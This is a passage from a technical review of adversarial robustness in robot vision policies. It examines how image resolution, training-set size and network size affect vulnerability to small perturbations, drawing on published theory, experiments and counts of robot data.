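No certified network exceeded the 80% validation accuracy that Lechner and colleagues consider necessary for acceptable behaviour on the robot. They describe the loss from certified training as several times larger than the gain from size, which is fairer than calling it an order of magnitude larger. For the largest network at level 1, the loss was 6.5 points and the gain from size was 3.6. The 80% threshold comes from the 2021 trials, in which a network with 84.7% accuracy passed every scenario and one with 76.8% passed five. The best certified networks now fall between those two accuracies, where no trials have been run. One of them may well get through the narrow hallway, but we can't tell from validation accuracy.

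### Evidence from other groups

Both studies are largely by the same people and use the same gesture and LiDAR data. Other groups have since trained driving and robot-arm models against worst-case changes. In *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that their method raised the average planning error on clean data from 1.08 to 1.28 metres for one driving model and from 0.73 to 1.08 metres for another, though planning error is an offline metric. The loss of clean performance was much smaller for a simulated robot arm in *RobustVLA*, by Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025). Clean success was 95.5%, against 96.0% for the original policy, and average success under 17 kinds of disturbance rose from 62.6% to 76.6%. Their training kept the standard objective alongside the worst-case one, and most of their disturbances were not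 deliberate attacks, so the result does not contradict the driving crashes, but it makes it unlikely that worst-case training always harms a robot's performance as much as it did in 2021.

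## Image resolution and vulnerability to small perturbations

An attacker can slightly change every value that enters a network, and a higher-resolution image has more values to change. Two theories predict that this makes networks that take larger images easier to fool. One attributes the vulnerability to how engineers build and initialise networks, the other to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. The difference matters for robots because better training could fix the first cause but not the second.

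### How many small changes add up

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a list of d slopes, one per input value. Each slope measures how fast the loss rises as that value rises. For a small perturbation, the loss changes by roughly the sum of each value's change times its slope. For a given budget ε, the fast gradient sign method gets the most out of this sum, because it makes every term positive:

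$$\delta L \;\approx\; \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right| \;=\; \varepsilon\,\|\partial_x L\|_1$$

The sum of absolute slopes is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. The approximation is first-order, so it ignores curvature in the loss.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) analyzes how this norm depends on d. In the simplest case, a single output neuron is connected directly to all d input values, so its slopes are its weights. Engineers usually start training from random weights with a variance of 1/d, which keeps the neuron's output at the same typical size however many inputs it has. Without this scaling, the signal in a deep network would grow or shrink drastically from layer to layer. A typical weight therefore has size 1/√d, and the norm adds up d of them to give about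 d × 1/√d = √d. An attacker who changes each input by ε can thus shift the output by about ε√d. Random noise of the same size shifts it by only about ε whatever d is, because the positive and negative terms mostly cancel.

In a deep network, the slope of the output with respect to one input value is a sum over all paths from that input to the output, and each path contributes the product of its weights. A wider network has more paths but smaller weights, and with the usual initialisation the two effects cancel exactly. The expected squared slope is therefore 1/d, where d is the number of input values, regardless of the number or width of the layers. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this for fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU activations. The proof does not cover residual networks such as ResNet50, although the same principles should extend to them. Average pooling, which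 averages neighbouring values, makes the slopes smaller. The proof applies only at the start of training, since training changes the weights.

The law predicts that vulnerability grows with the square root of the number of input values. A 256 × 256 gesture image has 64 times as many values as a CIFAR picture, so it should be about 8 times as vulnerable. The 160 × 48 input of the 2022 driving network has 7.5 times as many, which gives a factor of about 2.7, and ImageNet's usual 224 × 224 crop gives a factor of 7. A perturbation of ε = 1 on a gesture image should therefore raise the loss about as much as ε = 8 on a CIFAR picture. If the law still holds after training, applying the customary CIFAR budget of ε = 8 to larger pictures makes the test much harder.

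### What training does to the effect

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this by enlarging the CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side. They copied pixels, so the larger images contained no new information. They then trained one convolutional network for each combination of image size and adversarial training strength, keeping the number of parameters the same. They attacked the networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative method that starts from a random point within the perturbation budget. The budget was 0.08% of the pixel range, or about a fifth of one step on the 0 to 255 scale.

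After ordinary training, the gradient norm still grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability grew with it. Clean accuracy was the same at all four image sizes. Mild adversarial training weakened the dependence on image size. As adversarial training got stronger, the dependence weakened further and disappeared at about the strength where clean accuracy began to fall.

The experimenters also plotted accuracy against vulnerability for each image size, and the four curves overlapped once adversarial training was strong enough. This training had in effect undone the enlargement. A network can treat each block of copied pixels as one value, but ordinary training does not push it to do so.

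Real high-resolution pictures contain detail that copied pixels do not, so a repeat of the experiment used about 80,000 ImageNet pictures in 12 broad classes, at 256 × 256 pixels and at reduced sizes. Vulnerability depended on size in much the same way, but adversarial training achieved a better balance of accuracy and vulnerability on the full-size pictures than on the shrunken ones. This is an argument against shrinking a robot's camera images as a defence.

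Gradient norms were much higher on test images than on training images, and the gap widened with √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks tend to return to their initial gradient properties away from the training data. A robot that drifts into unfamiliar situations spends much of its time away from its training data, so it may be more vulnerable to small perturbations, though the experiment used CIFAR test images and no robot.

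### The geometric explanation

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reaches a similar prediction without reference to neural networks. An image with d values, each between 0 and 1, is a point in a d-dimensional cube, and a classifier divides this cube into one region per class. If one class's region takes up at most half the cube, the other classes fill at least half. When d is large, any set that fills at least half the cube comes very close to almost every point, by an isoperimetric inequality. Nearly all of the first class's region therefore lies within a short distance of another class.

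To get from points to pictures, the theorem needs an assumption about how the pictures of a class are distributed. Let U be the highest probability density anywhere in the class, relative to pictures spread evenly over the cube. Then a random picture from the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance ε, with probability

$$P \;\ge\; 1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

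Here ε is the length of the whole perturbation, not the largest change to one value. If every value changes by r, that length is r√d, so the same faint noise is a longer perturbation in a larger picture. For a change of 2 steps out of 255 and evenly spread pictures (U = 1), the formula gives a probability of at least 80% at CIFAR's size. At 256 × 256, the probability falls short of 1 by at most about 10⁻¹⁸.

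Evenly spread pictures, however, look like television static. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so photographs crowd into a tiny part of the cube and U can be enormous. Shafahi and colleagues illustrate this with MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pictures of handwritten digits. They replaced each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels and proved that the best possible classifier is exactly as hard to fool on the enlarged digits as on the originals if the perturbation is also b times as long. U grows just fast enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions. But networks with standard training were far easier to fool on the enlarged digits, and adversarial training removed the difference. This agrees with the CIFAR enlargement experiment, and the added vulnerability came from the training in both cases.

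The theorem is also weak for the attacks used in most robustness experiments, in which ε limits the change to each single value. The same formula applies, but with the per-value budget in place of the perturbation's length. For evenly spread images and a budget of 8 steps, or 0.031, it gives a lower bound of -4 on the probability, which is uninformative. The paper shows that this weakness is mostly real and not a gap in the proof. A tighter version can still give an informative bound when there are many classes and each fills a small part of the cube.

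In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) prove related limits under a stricter definition, which counts a changed input as adversarial only if the classifier's answer is wrong for the changed input itself. Their bounds assume evenly distributed inputs.

Networks trained on two sets of pictures of the same size can differ in how easily they fall for an attack, as expected if crowding matters. Shafahi and colleagues compared digits enlarged to 56 × 56, which have 3,136 values, with CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072. The CIFAR networks were far more vulnerable, with and without adversarial training. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, matched the sizes exactly by converting the digits to 32 × 32 colour pictures. They trained 20 pairs of networks for each of three designs, starting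 both networks in a pair from the same random weights, and again found the CIFAR-10 networks less robust. They then blended digits and CIFAR pictures half and half and trained networks to name either the digit or the object. Robustness differed between the two tasks although the pictures were of the same kind. They used only the fast gradient sign method, which may overstate how robust some of the networks were. Even so, input size alone can't predict how vulnerable a robot's network will be. A network that sees a bare table might differ a good deal in vulnerability from one that sees a crowded street at the same resolution.

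### The same pictures at four sizes

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) shrinks high-resolution pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side, so the content stays the same while the input dimension d grows 39-fold from the smallest size to the largest. It uses three datasets: 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes, and 17,411 computer-generated pictures, where the task is to tell which of ten image generators made each one.

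The researchers trained four network designs at each image size, once each with standard training, adversarial training, training on pictures cleaned by JPEG compression, and training on pictures cleaned by a denoising program. This gave 64 networks per dataset and 192 in all. For every test picture that a network classified correctly, an iterative attack searched for the smallest change that made the network misclassify it. The score is the mean squared change per pixel value that is enough to fool the network on 90% of those pictures, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. A higher score means a more robust network. The most robust network at each size had the following scores, in millionths.

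| Dataset | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels | Fall from 64 to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 667 | 100 | 73.6 | 43.2 | 15-fold |
| Food | 316 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.8 | 6-fold |
| Image generators | 71.1 | 37.5 | 6.48 | 3.08 | 23-fold |

On the seed pictures, the required distortion fell from 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ at 64 pixels to 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ at 400, so the typical change per value fell from about 6.6 steps out of 255 to about 1.7. These figures are for the winning network at each size, an EfficientNet at 64 pixels and a ResNet50 at 400, both with adversarial training. For the adversarially trained ResNet50 alone, the required distortion fell 5.6-fold, from 2.42 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.32 × 10⁻⁵, almost exactly as much as on the food pictures.

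Under the square-root law, the squared distortion should shrink in proportion to d, or 39-fold here. It shrank less than that for the most robust networks, as one would expect if adversarial training weakens the effect, and far more for some networks with standard training. On the image generators, the distortion needed to fool a standard ResNet50 fell about 130-fold, perhaps because generators leave such faint traces in a picture. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size varies too much for √d to be more than a rough guide.

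One model, built on the pretrained image encoder CLIP, resized every picture to 224 × 224 before processing it. With standard training, the distortion needed to fool it on the seed pictures still fell about tenfold as the original resolution increased. The number of values entering the network therefore cannot fully explain the drop. The size of the original picture also mattered, either because larger pictures contain finer detail or because they give the attacker more pixels to change.

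Networks for small pictures usually had lower clean accuracy, so high-resolution networks could still give more correct answers against very weak attacks. An attacker who wants to make a robot switch itself on must force one particular wrong answer, which took more distortion than causing any error at all. On the seed pictures, it took 3.8 times the squared distortion at 64 pixels and 2.3 times at 400. On the image generators, the ratio did not shrink with resolution, but the absolute distortion was tiny at every size.

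In the same study, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the assumption behind the geometric theorem. They drew the smallest box that held all the pictures of a class, aligned with the directions in which those pictures vary most. They expressed its volume as $e^{-\lambda d}$, where d is the number of dimensions, so a larger λ means a more tightly packed class. The calculation needs more pictures than dimensions, so they used small pictures and generated at least 30,000 altered copies per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and similar changes. From 32 to 96 pixels, average λ rose from 0.80 to 2.91 for the seed classes, from 0.82 to 2.27 for the food classes and from 1.28 to 2.70 for the image generators.

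Such crowding makes U at least $e^{\lambda d}$, and with that value the bound (given above in the form to which this team corrected it) becomes

$$P \;\ge\; 1-\frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{d\gamma}}\,e^{-d(\pi\gamma-\lambda)}$$

where γ is the mean squared change per value. The bound says something only if πγ exceeds λ. With λ = 0.8, γ would have to be above 0.25, a typical change of half the entire brightness range. Real attacks in this study succeeded with a γ of around 10⁻⁴ or less, thousands of times smaller. The theorem is still true, but it does not explain why these attacks work.

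This evidence is limited because the boxes come from pictures of at most 96 pixels and from altered copies, while the attacks went up to 400 pixels. Crowding also doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because crowded classes may still lie right next to each other. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the growing vulnerability comes from geometry combined with the real distribution of pictures, or from the design of the networks. The enlargement experiments support the network-design explanation, since adversarial training removed the effect there. But when the pictures had real detail, adversarial training did not remove it in any of the three datasets.

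### What current robot policies take in

Many recent robot-arm policies are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output actions. They are built on a large pretrained image-and-text model, which largely determines the input size. π0.5, a widely used policy from the company Physical Intelligence, receives each camera view at 224 × 224 pixels, according to *FoveaVLA* (Chen, Zha and colleagues, 2026). Its predecessor π0 appears to have the same input size, since *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) restored its ability to write text by moving its weights into a 224-pixel version of the underlying model. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fixed the input at 224 × 224 to compare image-and-text models from several families.

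Robot cameras can record far more pixels than a model takes as input. *PVI* (2026) describes a GR00T setup in which three cameras each record 480 × 640 pixels, and the software shrinks every image to the size the pretrained model requires. The robot-hand policy in *Universal Dexterous Functional Grasping via Demonstration-Editing Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses two cameras at 256 × 256 pixels to balance detail and speed.

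| Network | Pictures per decision | Input values (d) | √d relative to CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | One, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 1 |
| Driving network, 2022 | One, 160 × 48 | 23,040 | 2.7 |
| ImageNet classifier | One, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 7 |
| Gesture network, 2022 | One, 256 × 256 | 196,608 | 8 |
| π0.5 with two outside cameras | Two, 224 × 224 | 301,056 | 9.9 |
| Robot-hand policy | Two, 256 × 256 | 393,216 | 11.3 |

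Robot-arm policies are thus much closer to ImageNet than to CIFAR in input size. Each camera view is the size of an ImageNet image or slightly larger, and a policy with several cameras takes in more values than an ImageNet classifier. The 2022 driving network is about midway between CIFAR and ImageNet. ImageNet images are large enough to stand in for robot-arm images and CIFAR images are not, so ImageNet results are the better starting point for estimating how vulnerable an arm policy might be. The last column is only a rough guide, because large pretrained models are not freshly initialised and have residual connections.

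### Whether higher resolution makes robots more successful

If larger inputs make a model less robust, it matters how much they improve task performance. Zhang and colleagues tested this in *VLM4VLA* by training two policies at 224, 512 and 768 pixels and scoring them in the CALVIN simulator by the average number of tasks completed in sequences of five. The smaller model scored 3.856, 3.832 and 3.836, and the larger one 4.057, 4.062 and 3.998. With the image-processing part of the model frozen, scores fell slightly as the input grew.

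*HIVE-Bench* (2026) likewise reports that enlarging stored 224-pixel images to 320 pixels raised success on a set of simulated kitchen tasks only from 31.2% to 32.4%, which is within the margin of error. Enlarging an image gives the network more values to process but adds no detail. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), which describes the winning entry in a 2025 household-robot competition, reports a small-scale test of image quality at a fixed input size. Rendering scenes at 720 pixels and then shrinking them made no meaningful difference compared with rendering them directly at 224 pixels.

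Higher resolution helps when the extra pixels show something new. Chen and colleagues trained a version of π0.5 to predict where the gripper will be working next. They cropped that region from the full-resolution camera image and gave it to the policy as an additional 224 × 224 image. In 48 trials per policy on a real arm, the policy with two outside cameras and no crops succeeded 25.0% of the time. Training it to predict the region without showing it the crop raised this to 31.3%, and adding the crops raised it to 66.7%. That last gain, 17 more successes in 48 trials, is too large to be due to chance. The crops also double the number of images, but the tests on enlarged images suggest that the added detail is what matters.

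Higher image resolution also helped other kinds of system. *EVE* (2025) adds image-and-text models that check a policy's proposed actions, and performance in simulated household tasks improved significantly when these models received images rendered at 256 or 512 pixels. In *Embo-Harness* (2026), a general-purpose AI model controls the robot directly. Higher resolution improved its performance substantially, and the developers settled on 640 × 360 pixels. *RoboTeam* (2026) instead reduced the images for AI agents controlling robot arms to 128 × 80 pixels. One model then completed only 14 tasks, and its agents noted that they could no longer judge directly whether a blade was seated deeply enough. They enlarged images in code to compensate, but one agent noted that this added no resolution.

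None of these tests included an attacker, so they did not measure how much the extra detail reduces a robot policy's robustness. The number of input values is growing, though. The two-camera version of the policy by Chen and colleagues takes in eight 224 × 224 pictures per decision, counting crops and depth maps, or about 1.2 million values. That is eight times as many as an ImageNet input, and the square-root law would make the policy 2.8 times as vulnerable. But the crops and depth maps come from the same cameras, so an attacker who can alter only the camera pictures could not set those values independently.

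## Sample count: what robustness needs and what robot datasets hold

A network that has to withstand attacks can need many more training examples than one that only has to be accurate, and theory suggests that the difference grows with input size. Robot policies take in large camera images, so a small dataset could be a serious obstacle to making them robust. How serious it is depends on how many examples robustness requires and how many the dataset really contains, which is often far fewer than its number of frames.

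### Why robust learning takes more examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that, in a simple artificial problem, robustness can take many times more data than ordinary accuracy. Each example is a list of d numbers. Examples of one class scatter around a fixed list θ, and examples of the other class around −θ. The entries of θ have a typical size of 1, while the random scatter in each number can be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$. With that much scatter and a large d, any single number is only weak evidence of the class.

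One labelled example is still enough to build a classifier with an error of at most 1%. The classifier multiplies each number of a new input by the matching number of the stored example, adds up the products and predicts the class from the sign of the sum. The weak signals from the d numbers add up to about d, well above the noise in the sum.

An attacker can defeat this classifier easily, because the stored example consists mostly of scatter. Shifting every input number by ε in the harmful direction changes the sum by roughly $\varepsilon \cdot d \cdot d^{1/4}$, which is more than d unless ε is tiny. Averaging n stored examples shrinks the scatter by a factor of √n, and the attack shrinks with it. The average becomes robust when n reaches about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this many examples are enough and that no learning algorithm can do much better:

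$$\frac{c}{\log d} \;\le\; \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}} \;\le\; c'$$

Here c and c′ are constants, and ε is in the same units as the input values. With fewer examples than the lower limit, the expected robust error is close to 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. The lower limit holds even for an attacker who applies one fixed change to each class without knowing the network, so it also applies when conditions happen to change in a harmful direction.

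√d is 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture, 388 for an ImageNet crop and 443 for an image from the gesture robot. By this rule, the gesture network would need eight times as many examples as a CIFAR-10 network, but it had 1,825 training images compared with CIFAR-10's 50,000. Because the rule comes from a model with two clouds of random numbers, not real photographs, these figures suggest that larger images need more examples but not how many more.

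The number of extra examples that robustness requires also depends on the kind of data. In a second artificial problem by Schmidt and colleagues, every input number is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each number to +1 or −1 needs no extra ones, because the rounding undoes the attack. MNIST's handwritten digits are almost purely black and white, and adding a rounding step greatly reduced the number of images needed for robust training. Rounding does not help in the same way with photographs and camera frames, whose pixels take many values between black and white.

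The wide gap between training and test robustness on CIFAR-10 fits this account. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that fitted every training image under attack, but on the test images its robust accuracy was only 47%, compared with a clean accuracy of about 87%. As the training set grew on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

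Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed a much worse case. Each input is a pattern of +1s and −1s followed by one tiny number whose sign gives the correct answer. An ordinary learner can read that sign and always be right. An attacker can set the tiny number to zero, so a robust learner has to work out the answer from the pattern. The answers follow no rule, so the learner can only know the answers for patterns it has seen. With $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 7$ input numbers, $n$ examples cover at most one pattern in 64, which keeps robust accuracy below 51% even though a perfectly robust classifier exists. For 50,000 examples, 23 input numbers are enough.

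Prach and Lampert found a milder form of the problem in real images. CIFAR-10 pictures vary very little in certain directions, yet a network can reach good ordinary accuracy using those directions alone. A robust network cannot rely on them because a small perturbation is larger than the variation along them. More training data reliably raised robust accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The robust networks could fit their training images, so a lack of capacity did not limit their accuracy on new ones.

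### A scaling law for CIFAR-10

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used 238 training runs to measure how fast robustness improves with data in practice, which theory does not establish. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they produced up to 100 million new ones per dataset with image generators, using seven settings of different quality. They measured quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and would be 0 for a perfect match. FID ranged from 35.54 for the worst setting to 1.65 for the best.

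They trained eight sizes of one network design, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million images. Each network saw nearly every image only once. All runs used adversarial training with a budget of 8 and a ten-step attack, which makes a training step about nine times as expensive as an ordinary one. They then fitted a formula to the loss on attacked test images. For perfect generated images it becomes

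$$\text{loss} \;=\; \frac{6.69}{p^{\,0.24}} \;+\; \frac{9.89}{n^{\,0.23}} \;+\; 0.48$$

where p is the number of parameters and n the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, the second shrinks as the dataset grows, and the last never shrinks. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a straight line that converts loss into robust accuracy, with each 0.1 of loss costing about 7.5 percentage points.

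Robust accuracy improves slowly with more data because the exponent is only 0.23. Going from 5 million to 100 million images cuts the second term from 0.285 to 0.143, a gain of about 11 points of robust accuracy for twenty times the data. Halving the term again would take about another twenty times as many images. Because the two exponents are nearly equal, the best use of additional computing power is to increase network size and dataset size at about the same rate.

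With unlimited data and an unlimited network, only the constant 0.48 remains, which converts to about 90% robust accuracy. This ceiling depends on image quality. For a generator with an FID of 1.76, the constant is 0.56, or about 84%. An alternative formula that allows for overfitting on poor images gave a constant of 0.52 for perfect images, or about 87%. The fitted formula predicted the results for two generator settings not used in the fit, which is good support within the range of the experiments, but the ceiling lies far outside that range.

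A small study of people suggested why there may be a ceiling. The best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images, and three members of the research team and the AI model GPT-4 labelled these images. If the people had got all the other images right, their average would have been 90.46%. This is close to the fitted ceiling, though three colleagues are a small sample and the assumption about the other 7,371 images is generous. Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the images no longer showed their original class, because the attack had made a horse look like a dog, for example, so a budget of 8 is evidently large enough to change what a 32 × 32 picture shows. They estimated that reaching the human level by scale alone would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their largest run.

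### Current records

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. In April 2026 the best CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8 was still that of Bartoldson and colleagues, with 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. It has 366 million parameters and trained on 300 million different generated images, mixed with real ones at a ratio of seven to one. The second entry, a modified version of the same network, reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit because a stronger attack may lower it.

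Each of the top five networks was trained on at least 50 million generated images or is a modified version of one that was. The best entry that appears to use neither generated nor additional real images has about 58% robust accuracy. Some of the 16-point difference comes from larger networks rather than the extra data.

Generated images also reduced the loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness. On CIFAR-10, TRADES was about seven points below the 96% clean accuracy of standard training, and the current record holder is less than three points below it. Much of the loss that made adversarial training look so harmful to robots may therefore come from a shortage of data. This is encouraging for robots only if such data can be obtained for them. The generators learned from 5,000 real pictures of each class, and the label of a generated picture is the class the generator was given. A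 generated camera image for a robot would need a correct action to go with it.

On ImageNet, researchers usually test with a budget of 4. In 2024 AdvXL raised the best robust accuracy from about 60% to 71% by adversarially training a vision transformer with about a billion parameters on more than a billion web images. ImageNet's 1.28 million images are thus also too few for the best robust accuracy, although they are plenty for good ordinary accuracy.

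### Parameters needed for a smooth fit

A network with about as many parameters as training examples can usually fit the examples, just as n equations need n unknowns. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a smooth fit takes about d times more, or n × d parameters. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, Lip(f), which is the largest ratio between a change in the output and the length of the input change that causes it. If this constant is small, no small perturbation can change the output much. For a network f with p parameters,

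$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

up to constant and logarithmic factors. Here σ² is the noise level, the part of the correct answers that nobody could predict from the input, and τ is how far the network's average squared error on the training data lies below that level. The network must therefore have memorised some of the noise before the law applies.

The proof starts with a single function and random answers of +1 or −1. Many high-dimensional distributions satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function has almost the same value almost everywhere. A function with Lipschitz constant L therefore fits one random answer with probability at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$, and all n with probability at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with p parameters can represent roughly $e^{p}$ noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. For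 at least one of them to have a fair chance of fitting the data, p must be about as large as $nd/L^2$, and solving for L gives the law.

The law is close to the best possible, because a function with a small smooth bump at every training example fits all the answers with a bounded Lipschitz constant and only n(d + 1) parameters.

Counting every input value as a dimension gives the following products for the datasets in this comparison.

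| Dataset | Examples n | Input values d | n × d | Parameters of large networks trained robustly for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3,072 | 1.5 × 10⁸ | 3.7 × 10⁸, with generated images |
| Gesture set | 1,825 | 196,608 | 3.6 × 10⁸ | 3.0 × 10⁸ |
| Driving set | About 200,000 frames | 23,040 | 4.6 × 10⁹ | 7.7 × 10⁶ |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 1,281,167 | 150,528 | 1.9 × 10¹¹ | About 10⁹ |

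The gesture set has the fewest examples but a larger product than CIFAR-10 because its images are much bigger. The largest vision transformer in the gesture experiment had a parameter count close to this product and was among the most robust networks there, but its design also differed from that of the less robust networks. The driving networks' parameter counts were hundreds of times smaller than the product for their data. If the law applied directly to them, none of them could have fitted the noise in the steering data and stayed smooth.

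That condition is uncertain, mainly because nobody knows the right value of d. Photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and Bubeck and Sellke expect the law to hold for a smaller effective dimension, the number of independent ways in which the data vary. They quote an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet. With d = 40, the ImageNet product falls from 1.9 × 10¹¹ to about 5 × 10⁷, which ordinary networks already exceed. They also warn that a tightly packed set of images behaves as if it had more dimensions than it does, so 40 may be too low for this purpose.

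Bubeck and Sellke checked their law on MNIST, which has 60,000 images, assuming an effective dimension between 15 and 150. Under the law, a robust network then needs about 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. In earlier experiments by another group, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from 10% to 90% at about 2 × 10⁵ parameters and reached 95% at 3 × 10⁶. The two ranges overlap, though the tenfold uncertainty in the dimension makes an overlap easy to achieve. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke used the full collection of 14 million images and an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the pixel count. They predicted that good robust networks would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, but called this discussion highly speculative. Most robust ImageNet networks are trained on the 1,000-class subset, and the same reasoning with its 1.28 million images gives only about 2 × 10⁹ parameters.

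A robot's images may have an especially low effective dimension. If a fixed camera watches an arm and three balls on a table, the arm's six joint positions and the balls' six coordinates determine most of what it records. But an attacker who changes individual pixels is not limited to realistic images, so a sample count based on effective dimension may be too low to protect against such an attacker.

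The isoperimetry assumption matters as much as the value of d. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops it and, for networks with parameters of limited size, proves a bound with √(n/p) in place of √(nd/p). For data that doesn't satisfy isoperimetry, the proof therefore doesn't show that a smooth fit needs d times as many parameters.

Robot recordings also break the assumption that examples are independent. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, extended the law to inputs that form a Markov chain, a sequence in which each input depends on the one before. The bound keeps the same rate, with n as the full number of inputs. However, the theorem requires the noise in the answers to be independent from one input to the next, whereas a human demonstrator who moves too far to the left usually does so for many frames in a row. As stated, the theorem also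 needs thousands of times more inputs than parameters, but camera-based robot policies usually have more parameters than training frames. The theorem therefore gives little reason to count each frame as a full example in robot learning.

### Counting robot data by frames

Lechner and colleagues claimed in 2022 that robot datasets are orders of magnitude smaller than ImageNet. This is true of their gesture dataset, but for video it depends on what counts as a sample. If each frame counts, a single camera recording ten frames a second produces as many images as ImageNet's 1,000-class subset in less than 36 hours.

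One driving dataset, used to compare prediction error with driving quality, has 80 hours of recordings from three cameras. At ten frames a second this comes to

$$80 \times 3{,}600 \times 10 \times 3 \;=\; 8{,}640{,}000$$

images, nearly seven times as many as ImageNet's subset. If frames are the samples, the 2022 claim is false for this dataset.

Three cameras recorded each instant, however, so the 8.64 million images come from 2.88 million instants, and neighbouring instants differ very little. If a car meets a new situation every ten seconds, which is a plausible figure, then 80 hours contain 28,800 situations, one for every 44 images in ImageNet. By that count the claim is again roughly right, though slightly exaggerated. ImageNet's image count is a better guide to its variety than the driving dataset's is, because photographs collected from the web include far fewer near-duplicates.

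### What 200 demonstrations contain

The difference between frames and situations is easiest to see in a small dataset with a known structure. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) recorded a person steering a small robot arm to pick up a green ball and put it in a basket while two red balls lay nearby. Cowling then trained four kinds of policy on up to 200 of these demonstrations, each lasting about 17 seconds at 30 frames a second. The number of examples in the set varies by five orders of magnitude, depending on what counts as an example.

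| What one counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Camera images, from two cameras | 205,584 |
| Frames | 102,792 |
| Frames after cutting the idle start of each demonstration | About 84,900 |
| Arrangements of the balls | 200 |
| Recording batches, each with slightly different lighting | 9 |
| Arms, tables and operators | 1 |

The set has twice as many frames as CIFAR-10's training set has images, but only 1/250 as many arrangements of the balls. The frames within a demonstration are still useful, because the arm passes through different positions on its way to the ball. However, they all show the same arrangement under the same lighting, so the policy can't learn from them where else the ball might be.

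Statisticians have a formula for samples that come in groups, which gives a rough idea of the effective sample count:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \;=\; \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

Here n is the number of frames, m is the number of frames per group (514) and r is the correlation between two frames of the same group. The effective sample count is the full number of frames when r = 0 and the number of demonstrations, 200, when r = 1. A correlation of 0.1 reduces 102,792 frames to about 2,000, and 0.5 reduces them to about 400. The formula is exact only for estimating an average, not for training a network. The value of r also varies within a dataset. It is close to 1 for the ball's starting position and much lower for the elbow angle, so the effective sample count differs for each thing a policy has to learn.

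*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, recovers the positions of the balls from the front camera's images to show how densely the demonstrations cover the table. The green ball starts in an area about 200 millimetres wide, between 70 and 290 millimetres from the camera. The paper measures coverage by the distance from the green ball in each of 25 demonstrations kept out of training to the nearest green ball in the training set. The median distance was 19 millimetres with 12 training demonstrations, 12 millimetres with 50 and 5 millimetres with 200. With 12 demonstrations, 9 of the 25 held-out balls lay outside the area the training balls spanned. With 50 or more, 5 did, all at the edges of the camera's view.

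These distances fall roughly as expected for points spread over a flat surface, where halving the gap takes four times as many points. With k independent factors the rule becomes

$$\text{gap} \;\propto\; n^{-1/k}$$

If the policy also had to cover every position of the two red balls equally well, k would be 6, and halving the gap would take 64 times as many demonstrations. Lighting, table height and object shape would each add to k. Networks do not need such dense coverage of every factor, since a good one learns to ignore the red balls. But it can learn to ignore only factors that vary in its training data, and the table and the arm never varied.

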